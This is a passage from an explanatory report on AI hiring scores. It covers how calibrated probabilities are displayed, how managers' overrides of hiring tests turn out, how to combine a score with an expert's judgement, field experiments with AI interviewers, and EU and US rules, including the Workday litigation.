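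Recruiters rarely get feedback like this. Participants in the experiment learned the correct answer within seconds, whereas an employer with 30 hires a year would need about 20 months to see 50 outcomes. Because of selective labels, the recruiter would also learn little from those outcomes about the tool's low scores. The dots task was unusually favourable, since someone who knew the AI's pattern could have been right 97% of the time.

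*Engaging with AI* (2025) compared interfaces and found that people who saw the AI's confidence relied on the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. But *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that people's confidence in their own answers moves towards the AI's stated confidence, so a recruiter who sees "95% confident" before recording how sure she is may partly repeat the tool's answer. When the AI acted as a peer, participants whose self-confidence was poorly calibrated tended to reach less accurate joint decisions, with a correlation of −0.43 between calibration error and accuracy.

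Evidence from working recruiters is very limited. Li and Steyvers studied members of the public, and Nair and colleagues held a workshop with recruiters but did not measure decisions. Dell'Acqua studied recruiters, but gave them one overall accuracy figure for the tool rather than a confidence score for each applicant.

### Percentages, frequencies, bands, words and reasons

*U-Lens* (2026) sorts displays of uncertainty into numbers, graphics and words, and cites earlier research in which verbal expressions affected people's trust, their agreement with the AI and their decisions. An employer could present the same applicant from the invented pool's 70% group, whose corrected probability is 50%, in several ways:

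| Format | What the recruiter might see |
|---|---|
| Percentage | 50% chance of meeting the performance standard |
| Frequency | Of 110 past applicants with this score, 55 met the standard |
| Band | Medium |
| Words | May meet the standard |
| Reason | Has the required skills but only one year of experience |

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) cites earlier work showing that expressing uncertainty in words feels more natural, while numbers are more precise and usually less ambiguous. In its own tests, a model trained to use numbers did about as well as models trained to use words, or slightly better. A supplier therefore has no obvious technical reason to avoid numbers.

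Verbal confidence labels are riskier when a language model chooses the words. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compared the probabilities that language models attach to words such as "likely" with a benchmark that combines 20 studies of people. The models mostly ranked the words in the same order as people did but gave them higher probabilities. If a model uses "likely" to mean 80% and a recruiter reads it as 70%, she will underestimate the applicant's chance each time the model uses the word. The probability attached to "possible" varied most across the models, and for a few models, converting words to numbers and back worked no better than chance. An employer that wants verbal labels can avoid these problems by fixing a probability range for each label and printing the range beside it.

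Frequencies show how much evidence there is. "45 of 60" is much stronger evidence than "6 of 8", although both equal 75%. A supplier that has never collected outcome records also cannot honestly give a frequency. The argument for frequencies here is that they are clear, since the recruiter experiments above did not test them.

Bands are quick to read but, like star ratings, can hide differences that affect the decision. If "medium" covers everything from 20% to 60%, applicants at 25% and 50% look the same, even though, under the costs in the last section, the first would go to an expert and the second straight to an interview.

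Giving reasons for a recommendation can raise confidence without improving decisions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants' accuracy rose to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after they also saw an explanation, although they had become more confident. The AI was right about 76% of the time, and participants knew this, so many were rejecting good advice. Each extra point of confidence before seeing the AI's answer lowered the odds of adopting a conflicting recommendation by about 42%. A reason is still useful in hiring when it contains a fact that the recruiter can check, such as a missing licence.

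People also respond differently depending on which part of an answer the display marks as uncertain. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty cues for individual words or word parts, for relations within an answer, and for the answer as a whole. Word-level cues made people agree with the AI more but didn't make them better at finding its errors. Cues about relations led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, perhaps because they treated the display as a substitute for checking. A recruiter who sees uncertain phrases highlighted in an interview summary might likewise assume that the rest is right and not listen to the recording.

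### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Employers may find it harder to notice recruiters who reject good advice than those who follow bad advice, because an override can look like careful judgement. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied the consequences of overrides at 15 companies hiring for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their skills, personality and likely behaviour at work. The test supplier used earlier workers' results to turn the answers into a green, yellow or red rating. Hiring managers could see the rating but were free to ignore it.

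The companies introduced the test at different times in different places, so the researchers could compare locations with and without it. Workers stayed about 25% longer when managers had the test results, so even three coloured bands gave managers useful information. Length of stay is a crude measure of success, but it matters in these jobs because the median completed job lasted 99 days and workers spent the first weeks in paid training.

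Hoffman and colleagues then examined exceptions, which occur when a manager hires someone with a lower rating while a higher-rated applicant goes unhired:

exception rate = number of exceptions ÷ largest number possible in that pool

Suppose five green, three yellow and two red applicants compete for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and a yellow. The manager has hired the yellow over the three remaining greens, which counts as three exceptions. The maximum is 19, from hiring both reds and one yellow, so the exception rate is 3 ÷ 19, or about 16%. Dividing by the maximum makes it fairer to compare managers whose applicant pools differ. The average exception rate across pools was 22%.

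The data cover 445 managers and 91,000 people hired after the test was introduced. Each standard deviation increase in a manager's exception rate was associated with workers staying 6% to 7% less time. Introducing the test lengthened employment by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% where the rate was one standard deviation higher. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful that the test had missed, those who made more exceptions should have made better hires.

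Hoffman and colleagues could not see job offers, so some exceptions may not have been overrides. A manager might have hired a yellow applicant because every green one had turned the job down. The result held when the researchers used only pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely but still possible.

Alternatively, some managers may have faced unusually weak green applicants and been right to prefer a yellow one. To check, the researchers looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over but who got a job later. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, although that estimate is imprecise. Compared with reds hired as exceptions, passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. These results make it less likely that managers had spotted hidden strengths in the applicants they chose,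 but the comparison includes only passed-over applicants who eventually got a job.

Managers might also have made exceptions to hire people who worked faster but left sooner. Six of the companies recorded output per hour, covering 62,427 workers. Where exceptions were one standard deviation more common, workers completed 0.11 fewer tasks an hour, against an average of 8.4, a difference within the margin of error. The data give no sign that exceptions brought in more productive people.

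The researchers did not assign exception rates at random, and managers who made many exceptions may have differed in other ways. The jobs also involved simple, individual work, and the people choosing staff generally did not supervise them afterwards. Hoffman and colleagues caution that a manager's own information may be more useful in skilled work with complex tasks. Comparing managers also does not show that those who made few exceptions should have made none, because their overrides may have been cases where they knew something the test had missed.

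## Combining the score with an expert's judgement

An expert can improve on a hiring score only by adding information the score lacks, such as knowledge of the job or evidence from an interview. An employer can combine the two more systematically than the companies in Hoffman and colleagues' study did by deciding in advance what the expert will judge, when the expert will see the score, and how much weight the score and the expert's judgement will each get.

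### A review procedure

The order of the steps matters because people find it hard to ignore a score once they have seen it.

1. Define the criteria. The employer writes down what the job requires and what weak, adequate and strong evidence of each requirement looks like.
2. Rate the evidence. The expert reads the application or watches the interview, rates each criterion and gives an overall pass or fail without seeing the score.
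3. Reveal the score. The system locks the expert's ratings and then displays the corrected probability.
4. Combine the two. The employer applies a rule that it chose before the applications arrived.
5. Record any override. An expert who disagrees with the combined result can change it, but has to write down the reason.
6. Compare with outcomes. The employer later checks the score, the expert's rating and the final decision against what happened.

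Rating applications blind takes time, so an employer might do it only for those in the review band. The expert would then know that every application had a middling score, unless the employer mixed in some from outside the band, as in the audit of rejections.

### Checking facts and giving a second opinion

"Human review" can mean checking the facts the software relied on, such as whether the applicant really lacks a licence, or judging how well the applicant would do the job. A reviewer can do one well and the other badly.

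The remedy for a factual error in an applicant's record is to correct it and run the tool again. Suppose a tool gives an applicant 14% because the parser dropped her last job, and 50% once a recruiter restores it. A recruiter who raised the score without correcting the record would have to guess how much to add. Fact-checkers need to see what the software extracted from the file, but not the score. If the same person checks the facts and judges the applicant, the system can show only the extracted facts.

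Skills listed on a CV may need checking. In the AI interviews that Aka and colleagues studied at micro1, about 21% of the applicants who completed an interview for a software job had listed at least one required skill on their CV that the AI rated "Not Familiar". The researchers had an independent developer, who could not see the AI's ratings, judge the same skills from 60 transcripts. The developer agreed with 96.1% of the 180 ratings, and in all seven disagreements the AI had given the higher rating. An employer can test its own tool this way in a few days.

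Human checks also miss some errors. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes experiments by Takano in which human checkpoints reduced the number of unsupported claims in CVs but did not remove every subtle error.

### Combining the two in odds

Suppose the expert passes 70% of the people who would succeed and 30% of those who would fail. A pass is then evidence of success, and its strength is the ratio of the two shares:

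new odds = old odds × (share of successes the expert passes ÷ share of failures the expert passes)

An applicant from the invented pool's 50% group has a corrected probability of success of 25%, or odds of 0.33. The expert passes 70% of applicants who would succeed and 30% of those who would fail, so a pass multiplies the odds by 0.7 ÷ 0.3 = 2.33. The new odds are 0.78, which is a probability of 44%. Counting people gives the same answer. Of the 180 applicants in that group, 45 would succeed and 135 would fail. The expert passes about 31.5 of the 45 and 40.5 of the 135, for a total of 72, and 31.5 ÷ 72 is 44%.

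If the employer had started from the uncorrected 50%, the same calculation would have given 70%. A calibration error in the score carries through the multiplication, so the expert's opinion does not correct it.

If the expert fails the applicant, the odds are multiplied by 0.3 ÷ 0.7 = 0.43 instead.

| Corrected probability | After an expert pass | After an expert fail |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 11% | 2% |
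| 14% | 28% | 7% |
| 25% | 44% | 13% |
| 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 88% | 56% |

With the 20% cutoff from the earlier cost example, the expert's verdict changes the decision only for the applicants with scores of 14% and 25%. An expert this accurate can't change the decision for anyone scoring below about 10% or above about 37%, so the employer has no reason to ask for a second opinion on them, although it may still need to check facts about them.

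The employer has to estimate the 70% and 30% from its own records. With outcomes for 50 successes and 50 failures, the multiplier for a pass could plausibly be from 1.5 to 3.7, which would put the 44% between 33% and 55%. The records must also include people whom the expert failed, so the employer needs to advance some of them by lottery.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the odds assumes that the score and the expert's verdict are conditionally independent given the outcome. Among people who would succeed, the expert must be equally likely to pass those with high scores and those with low scores, and the same must hold among people who would fail.

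An expert who has already seen the score is likely to break this assumption. In an extreme case, the expert passes everyone in the invented pool's top two groups and fails everyone else. That expert passes 100 of the 200 people who would succeed (50%) and 70 of the 800 who would fail (8.75%). The ratio of these rates is 5.7, which makes the expert look very well informed. The formula would then raise an applicant's estimated chance of success from 50% to 85%, although the expert has added no information and half of the people in that applicant's group would still fail.

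Hiding the score prevents the expert from copying it, but the expert's judgement and the score will still partly overlap if both are based on the same CV. Both may favour a candidate with a famous former employer. The employer can allow for this by calculating the expert's pass rates within each score group. If the expert passes 60% of the candidates in the 25% group who succeed and 40% of those who fail, the multiplier is 1.5, and a pass raises the probability to 33% instead of 44%.

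An employer with several hundred outcomes can fit one equation to all the groups:

log-odds of success = a + b × log-odds of score + c × expert's rating

The fitted weight *c* measures what the expert's rating adds once the score is known. It will be near zero if the expert only repeats what the tool has counted, which is one reason to give the expert new evidence, such as a work sample or an interview, before asking for a second opinion.

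### The case for a formula

The odds calculation is one way to combine evidence by a fixed rule. An employer could instead show the expert all the evidence and accept the expert's conclusion. Psychologists call the first approach mechanical and the second clinical or holistic, and they have compared the two for decades. In 1996, Grove and Meehl contrasted using a formula, graph or table with reaching an informal conclusion "in the head".

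*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of employees and students. The experts always had roughly the same information as the formula, and often had more. The table gives the average correlation of the experts' and the formula's predictions with the later outcome.

| Outcome | Formula | Expert's overall judgement |
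|---|---:|---:|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade point average | 0.58 | 0.48 |

An applicant rated two standard deviations above the mean would have an 84% chance of above-average job performance if the correlation were 0.44 and a 72% chance if it were 0.28, based on the bell-curve formula used earlier for validity coefficients.

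The formula's advantage in predicting job performance may be somewhat smaller than the average of 0.16 suggests. Some formulas used weights that researchers had fitted to the same people the formulas were then tested on, which overstates their accuracy. With the strictest correction for this, the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes in the analysis, though it never reversed. But in five of the nine job performance samples, the formula gave every measure equal weight, so there were no weights to fit. The formula still did better than the experts in all five, by 0.07 to 0.12, which is a smaller but more trustworthy advantage.

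The main explanation is that experts weigh information inconsistently. An expert may give a lot of weight to the interview for one applicant and to work history for the next, and these shifts usually make the predictions worse. Kuncel and colleagues cite earlier research in which a formula that copied an expert's average weights predicted better than the expert did, because the expert knew what mattered but did not apply it evenly.

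Experts are still needed, since many of the formulas used interview ratings and other human assessments as inputs. People were good at collecting and rating the evidence but worse at combining it, so in the procedure above the expert rates each criterion and a rule combines the ratings.

The rule can be as simple as adding up a test score, a grade and an interview rating with equal weights (Neumann, 2021). An employer with too few hires to estimate weights can take them from published research, or ask several experts to agree on them before they see any applicants.

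### When an expert should overrule it

Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book started much of this research, also described a case where someone should ignore a formula's prediction. The formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema this week because he nearly always does, but the person using it knows that he has just broken his leg.

Broken-leg cases also occur in hiring. A tool may mark down an applicant for leaving three jobs within a year of starting each one, when the expert knows that all three firms closed. Or the expert may know that an applicant for a driving job lost her licence last week. In both cases the expert has a specific fact that the tool lacks, and it would clearly change the chances of anyone in the same position.

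Most overrides probably have a weaker basis than that, and Dell'Acqua's recruiters were usually wrong when they overrode the more accurate tools. Kuncel and colleagues cite evidence that experts' judgements add little or nothing to the predictions of a simple formula based on the same information. That evidence doesn't cover experts with private knowledge, but many experts in the 2013 analysis had more information about the applicants than the formula used, and they still predicted less well on average.

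Another defence of discretion is that jobs change and a formula can go out of date. Kuncel and colleagues reply that the main components of job performance have been stable for decades, and that formulas tolerate moderate errors in their weights. The point about weights is less reassuring now than it was in 2013. On the freelance site that Galdin and Silbert studied, a formula that relied heavily on written proposals would have become much less accurate once language models spread. But the employer can deal with this by lowering the weight on writing for everybody, while an expert who makes the same adjustment case by case is likely to make it unevenly.

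An applicant with a 25% score may also differ from other people with that score. This helps the expert only if she can say what the difference is and why it matters for the job. An override form can include a question about each, and "not a good fit" would not answer either one.

Giving managers discretion can have benefits other than accuracy. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* reports two studies by Zhou and colleagues in which applicants thought better of an organisation when a manager reviewed the AI's rejection. An employer should not rely on that effect if its managers confirm every rejection without reading the file.

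### Experiments on people and AI together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports results in standard deviations, so a difference of 0.5 means half the typical spread in performance.

| Comparison | Average difference |
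|---|---:|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| Same, in decision tasks | −0.27 |
| Same, where people alone did better than AI | +0.46 |
| Same, where AI alone did better than people | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI's help, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. A supplier can therefore truthfully say that recruiters improve with its tool, even if the tool would have done better without them. Neither displaying the AI's confidence nor providing explanations made a significant difference to the results.

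One research team's results illustrate the pattern. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI, but the experiments did not test this directly.

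These results are partly out of date, because the experiments used AI from 2023 or earlier. Few of them concerned anything like hiring. In over 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, so the analysis mostly measures discretionary combination and provides almost no evidence about blind ratings combined by a formula. Only three experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance. Their average result was positive, at +0.22, but far too uncertain to rely on.

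Later work suggests the losses may not be permanent. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed all 74 papers behind the 2024 result and found that most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn when they could rely on the AI. Experiments that told participants the right answers tended to have better combined results. Explanations were associated with gains when participants also got this feedback and with losses when they did not. These comparisons are between different experiments, so other differences could explain the results, and the paper calls for experiments that vary feedback directly. Employers would find it hard to reproduce these conditions because recruiters rarely get prompt feedback.

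### AI interviewers in two field experiments

Two large field experiments tested a different division of labour, in which AI collected evidence and people made the decisions. In the larger of the two experiments by Aka and colleagues, micro1 advertised one junior software job and received nearly 37,000 applications. After removing people who had applied more than once, the researchers randomly assigned 25,536 of the remaining 34,493 applicants to a process with an AI interview and the rest to ordinary CV screening.

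Recruiters chose 35 finalists from each group. A hiring manager, who did not know which process a finalist had come through, passed 19 from the AI process and 12 from the other. The difference is 20 percentage points, but a difference this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. Adjusting for the finalists' characteristics raises it to 26 points and makes it statistically significant.

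Their other experiment gives a cleaner test of the AI report. All 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs had completed the AI interview, but only some recruiters saw the results. Of the finalists those recruiters chose, 46% passed the final interview, compared with 29% of the finalists chosen by recruiters who had only the CV and its score. Recruiters with the report chose people with slightly lower CV scores but much better skill ratings, so the report gave them evidence that the CV lacked. However, each recruiter worked under only one condition, so some of the difference may reflect differences between the recruiters. Two of the four researchers are affiliated with micro1.

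In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied 70,884 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to an interview with a recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Both types of interview followed the same guide, and every applicant who finished an interview then took a language and reasoning test.

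Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73% got job offers, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a recruiter. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month, partly because more of them got offers. Among people who accepted an offer, those in the AI group were still 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to stay for at least a month, so the extra hires do not seem to have been worse. The 2026 version of Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* also reports that hired workers' productivity did not decline.

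People kept more of the decisions in the Philippine experiment than at micro1:

| Task | Aka and colleagues | Jabarian and Henkel |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewing | AI | AI or recruiter |
| Rating the interview | AI | Recruiter |
| Choosing finalists | Recruiter | No separate stage |
| Final decision | Hiring manager, without the AI report | Recruiter, with the transcript, recording and test results |

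At micro1, the process also removed many people before anyone made a decision about them. Only a quarter of the applicants invited to the AI interview completed it. Recruiters could still have chosen from the 19,133 who did not, but in practice ignored them. The interviews cut recruiters' work from about 160 hours to 82, by the researchers' estimate, and took up about 4,170 hours of applicants' time.

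The Philippine recruiters worked from agreed criteria, including customer service experience and spoken English, but had no fixed rule for combining the interview rating with the test results. They gave higher interview ratings to applicants whom the AI had interviewed, then put less weight on those ratings and more on the language test. This change in weighting may have been a sensible response to an unfamiliar kind of interview, or it may be the inconsistency that Kuncel and colleagues warn about. The experiment can't show which, because it had no group in which decisions were made by formula.

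The experiment also changed more than who conducted the interview. Recruiters who interviewed an applicant also judged that applicant, while those who judged an AI interview had never spoken to the person. Some of the benefit could come from separating interviewing from judging, which an employer could do without AI. That would take extra time, and eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as their own. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian cautions that current voice AI is probably best suited to high-volume, structured roles.

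### Testing the score, the expert and the combination

An employer can test its own combination by comparing all the methods on the same applicants. If the expert rates each file before seeing the score, the employer can work out from the records what the score alone, the expert alone and the stated rule would each have decided. This table makes this comparison for the invented pool, with the 20% cutoff and the expert who passes 70% of successes and 30% of failures. As before, advancing a failure costs 1 unit, rejecting a success costs 4 and reading a file costs 0.1.

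| Method | Advanced | Failures advanced | Successes rejected | Cost of errors | Cost with reading |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Score alone | 350 | 205 | 55 | 425 | 425 |
| Expert alone | 380 | 240 | 60 | 480 | 580 |
| Both, combined in odds | 331 | 175 | 44 | 351 | 394 |

The expert is less accurate than the score but still improves the result, because the two make different mistakes. The expert also reads only the 430 files in the 14% and 25% groups. If the expert's opinions largely matched the score, the third row would be little better than the first, and the reading might cost more than it saved.

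A real employer needs outcomes for applicants whom each method would have rejected, so it must again advance some of them by lottery. Whoever judges the outcome should not know the score, the expert's rating or how the applicant got through, as with the hiring manager at micro1. A manager who knows that the tool rated someone highly may go easy on that person, which would make the tool appear to have been right.

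The final decisions, including overrides, then form a fourth method to compare with the stated rule. The two differ only where somebody overrode the rule, so those cases decide whether discretion helped. For people whom an expert advanced against the rule:

units saved = (4 × successes) − (1 × failures)

Suppose experts advance 40 applicants whose combined probability averaged 12%. If that estimate was accurate, about 5 will succeed and the overrides will lose about 15 units. If 12 succeed, the overrides save 48 − 28 = 20 units, and the experts evidently knew something that the combined probability didn't capture. The break-even point is 8 successes in 40, which matches the 20% cutoff.

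To judge overrides that reject people, the employer can interview a random quarter of these applicants anyway. If experts reject 80 people whose combined probability averaged 40%, the employer interviews 20 of them. If 8 pass, the experts have been turning away people worth seeing. If only 2 pass, the true rate is probably between 3% and 30%, so the experts had spotted a real weakness. The employer would still need more cases to be sure that rejecting them was right.

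Sorting the overrides by their recorded reasons makes the results more useful. If overrides based on a past employer's closure nearly always turn out well, the hiring company can add closures to its criteria so that every applicant benefits. If overrides based on general impressions do worse than the rule, the company can stop allowing them.

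## What the law requires of the score and the reviewer

None of the main EU or US rules on hiring software explicitly requires calibrated scores. Some require evidence that a score predicts something, others concern only how groups of applicants fare, and several set conditions for human review. An employer could comply with most of them while using badly calibrated scores. The table shows the rules as of December 2026.

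| Rule | Evidence that scores are accurate | Calibration | What the reviewer must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | Supplier must state accuracy and how it measured it | Not named | Interpret the output, guard against automation bias, override |
| EU privacy law (GDPR), Article 22 | Sound statistical methods expected | Not named | Reconsider the case and change the decision |
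| US Uniform Guidelines | Needed if the tool selects groups at substantially different rates | Not named | Nothing |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Not needed | Not named | Nothing |
| California civil rights rules | Bias testing counts as evidence in a dispute | Not named | Nothing specific |
| California privacy rules, from 1 January 2027 | Needed for one exemption | Not named | Interpret and analyse the output, change the decision |
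| Colorado SB 26-189, from 1 January 2027 | Applicants can correct wrong data | Not named | Reconsider an adverse decision |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act classes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. It exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people, so a tool that scores applicants can't use the exemption.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the supplier must declare that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. The Act doesn't specify which metrics to use, so a supplier could declare an AUC of 0.80. The invented tool has that AUC, but its probabilities are 13.6 points off for the average applicant. An employer that wants calibration figures will have to ask for them.

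A better argument for calibration comes from Article 14, which requires the supplier to design the system so that the person overseeing it can interpret its output correctly. A manager can hardly do that if only 75% of the applicants shown with a 90% score succeed and nothing in the product indicates this. Courts have not tested this reading because the duty does not apply yet.

The overseer must also be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The employer must choose people with the competence, training and authority to do this, and support them (Article 26). It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. An applicant seriously harmed by a decision can ask the employer for a clear explanation of the system's role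 and the main elements of the decision (Article 86).

Recalibration could create a problem because an employer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the supplier's much heavier duties. Converting a displayed 90% to 75% may not count as a substantial modification, but the employer should get the supplier to allow for it in the instructions.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring systems. The Act as adopted also exempts systems already on the market at the start date until their design changes significantly, so some older tools may remain exempt after that date.

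### When the score is itself the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to hiring scores. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's explanatory notes give online recruiting without human intervention as an example. Employers can rely on exceptions, such as the applicant's explicit consent, but must then let the applicant get human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

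Article 22 may apply to a hiring score even if a recruiter makes the final decision, following a December 2023 ruling by the EU Court of Justice. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated the probability that a woman would repay her debts, and a lender had refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in legal protection, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would not have to.

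The ruling did not concern employers and set no numerical threshold, but the court relied on a finding that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case. An employer can look for the same pattern in its own records. If recruiters are free to advance any of the 650 people below the invented employer's cutoff but advance only four, they are probably drawing strongly on the score. It would be harder to argue that they are doing so if they advanced 80.

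The court also referred to the GDPR's notes on using suitable mathematical and statistical methods and on minimising errors. A reliability table would be good evidence of both, although neither the notes nor the court required one. Under guidelines from the European data protection authorities, a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data, so a recruiter who sees only a score and a confirm button would not qualify.

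In February 2025, the court ruled in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit-scoring company, that a person can demand an intelligible account of how a company used her data. A complex formula is not enough. The court suggested explaining how different data would have changed the result. This would be easy with some hiring tools. An employer using the logistic regression described earlier, for example, could tell an applicant that a sixth year of experience would have raised her score from 70% to 75%.

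### Validation under the Uniform Guidelines

The Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, require more evidence of accuracy than the other US rules, but only when a selection method has an adverse impact on a racial, ethnic or sex group. The employer must then validate the method by showing that its scores correlate with job performance, that it samples the work itself, or that it measures a trait the job requires. The guidelines expressly bar employers from substituting promotional literature, testimonials or a tool's popularity for this evidence.

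Under the guidelines, a correlation should normally be statistically significant at the 5% level. That requires a correlation of about 0.36 with 30 hires, but only about 0.10 with 350. The invented tool's correlation of 0.38 among the 350 people hired would easily meet this standard, even though all its stated probabilities are too high. This kind of validation can therefore support using a score to rank applicants without supporting the probability beside each name.

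Under the guidelines, if one group tends to score lower, employers with enough data should check whether its members also perform correspondingly worse in the job. This is close to checking calibration by group. An employer that finds a mismatch still can't adjust scores by race or sex, because of the 1991 ban.

The guidelines set no standard for a reviewer, but they treat informal interviews and unscored application forms as selection methods too. If a recruiter's overrides have an adverse impact, the employer may have to validate the recruiter's judgement as well as the software.

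If the EEOC withdraws the guidelines, the statute behind them will still apply to practices with a disparate impact, meaning those that fall more heavily on a protected group, whether or not the employer intended it. Such practices must be "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The guidelines do not cover age or disability, which are central to the Workday case.

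### New York City, California and Colorado

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit within the year before an employer uses a covered tool, and the employer must publish a summary. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates:

scoring rate = share of a group with a score above the median for everyone in the data

impact ratio = group's scoring rate ÷ highest scoring rate of any group

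Suppose the invented pool has two groups of 500 people and a median score of 30%. If 200 people in one group and 150 in the other score above the median, the scoring rates are 40% and 30%, and the impact ratio is 0.75. Recalibrating the tool would not change the ratio, because the same people would still score above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

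The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. The employer must notify applicants at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

California's civil rights rules, in force since October 2025, apply even when software only assists a person's decision. They prohibit tools that unlawfully discriminate but do not require employers to test them. In a dispute, however, it matters whether the employer tested. According to the National Law Review's *US Employers Face Evolving State Obligations for Human Resources AI / ADMT Use*, relevant factors include the quality, recency and scope of the testing, its results, and the employer's response. An employer that measured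 a gap between groups and ignored it could therefore have trouble defending itself.

From 1 January 2027, the state's separate privacy rules apply to larger businesses that use software to replace or substantially replace human decision-making. An employer stays outside these rules if its reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Otherwise, the employer must give applicants notice and a right to opt out. It can refuse opt-outs for hiring if it uses the tool solely to assess how people would perform at work, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating. An employer that relies on this exemption should be ready to prove that the tool works.

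California has passed a more specific standard for human review, but it covers dismissal and discipline, not hiring. From July 2027, an employer that relies mainly on software for such a decision must have a person corroborate the decision with other evidence, such as personnel files or work samples, or with the data behind the software's output.

Colorado's SB 26-189, which replaces the state's AI Act of 2024, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers software that "materially influences" a hiring decision. As the National Law Review explains, applicants get notice when they encounter the tool and again within 30 days of an adverse outcome. They can see and correct their data and request meaningful human review. The state's attorney general has published draft rules. Under Connecticut's law, in force since October 2026, the test is instead whether the software was a "substantial factor".

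### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers using Workday's platform and was rejected for every one. He and other applicants claim that Workday's screening tools have a disparate impact by race, sex, age and disability, which Workday denies. The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* reports that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those based on disparate impact. She also accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent.

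In May 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed applicants aged 40 and over to receive notice of the age claim against Workday and join it. Workday had argued that it does not recommend applicants or predict their success. The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) rejected this argument and held that an applicant with a "low" skills match could count as having been denied a recommendation. It left open whether any match below "strong" would also count. Workday's tool can also display "Low" when it has too little data, so some of these applicants may have been denied a recommendation without any real assessment of their skills.

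That order applied a low standard of proof, close to asking whether the allegations were plausible. Later rulings have also mostly been about which claims can go ahead. In March 2026, Lin held that the federal age discrimination law protects applicants as well as employees, according to HR Dive. In June, she let claims under California law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). In July, she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately.

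The applicants asked for class status in September, and on 10 November Workday asked the court to refuse it and to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday says more than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, but that there is no evidence its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of them. It also says applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not. If so, a rejection alone is weak evidence that a score caused it. But applicants' accounts are not a random sample, and rejection rates could still differ between the two groups of employers. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027. The court has not found that the tools discriminated against anyone or that their scores were inaccurate.

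A ruling in May 2026 showed how hard it can be for applicants to get evidence about bias. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, the applicants could not obtain Workday's bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results for legal advice. They also could not get the customers' applicant data from Workday, because Workday did not control it, even though some customers had told them to ask Workday. An employer can keep its own tests confidential in the same way. California's civil rights rules invite employers to use such tests in their defence, but an employer that does so would generally have to disclose them.

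### Kistler v. Eightfold

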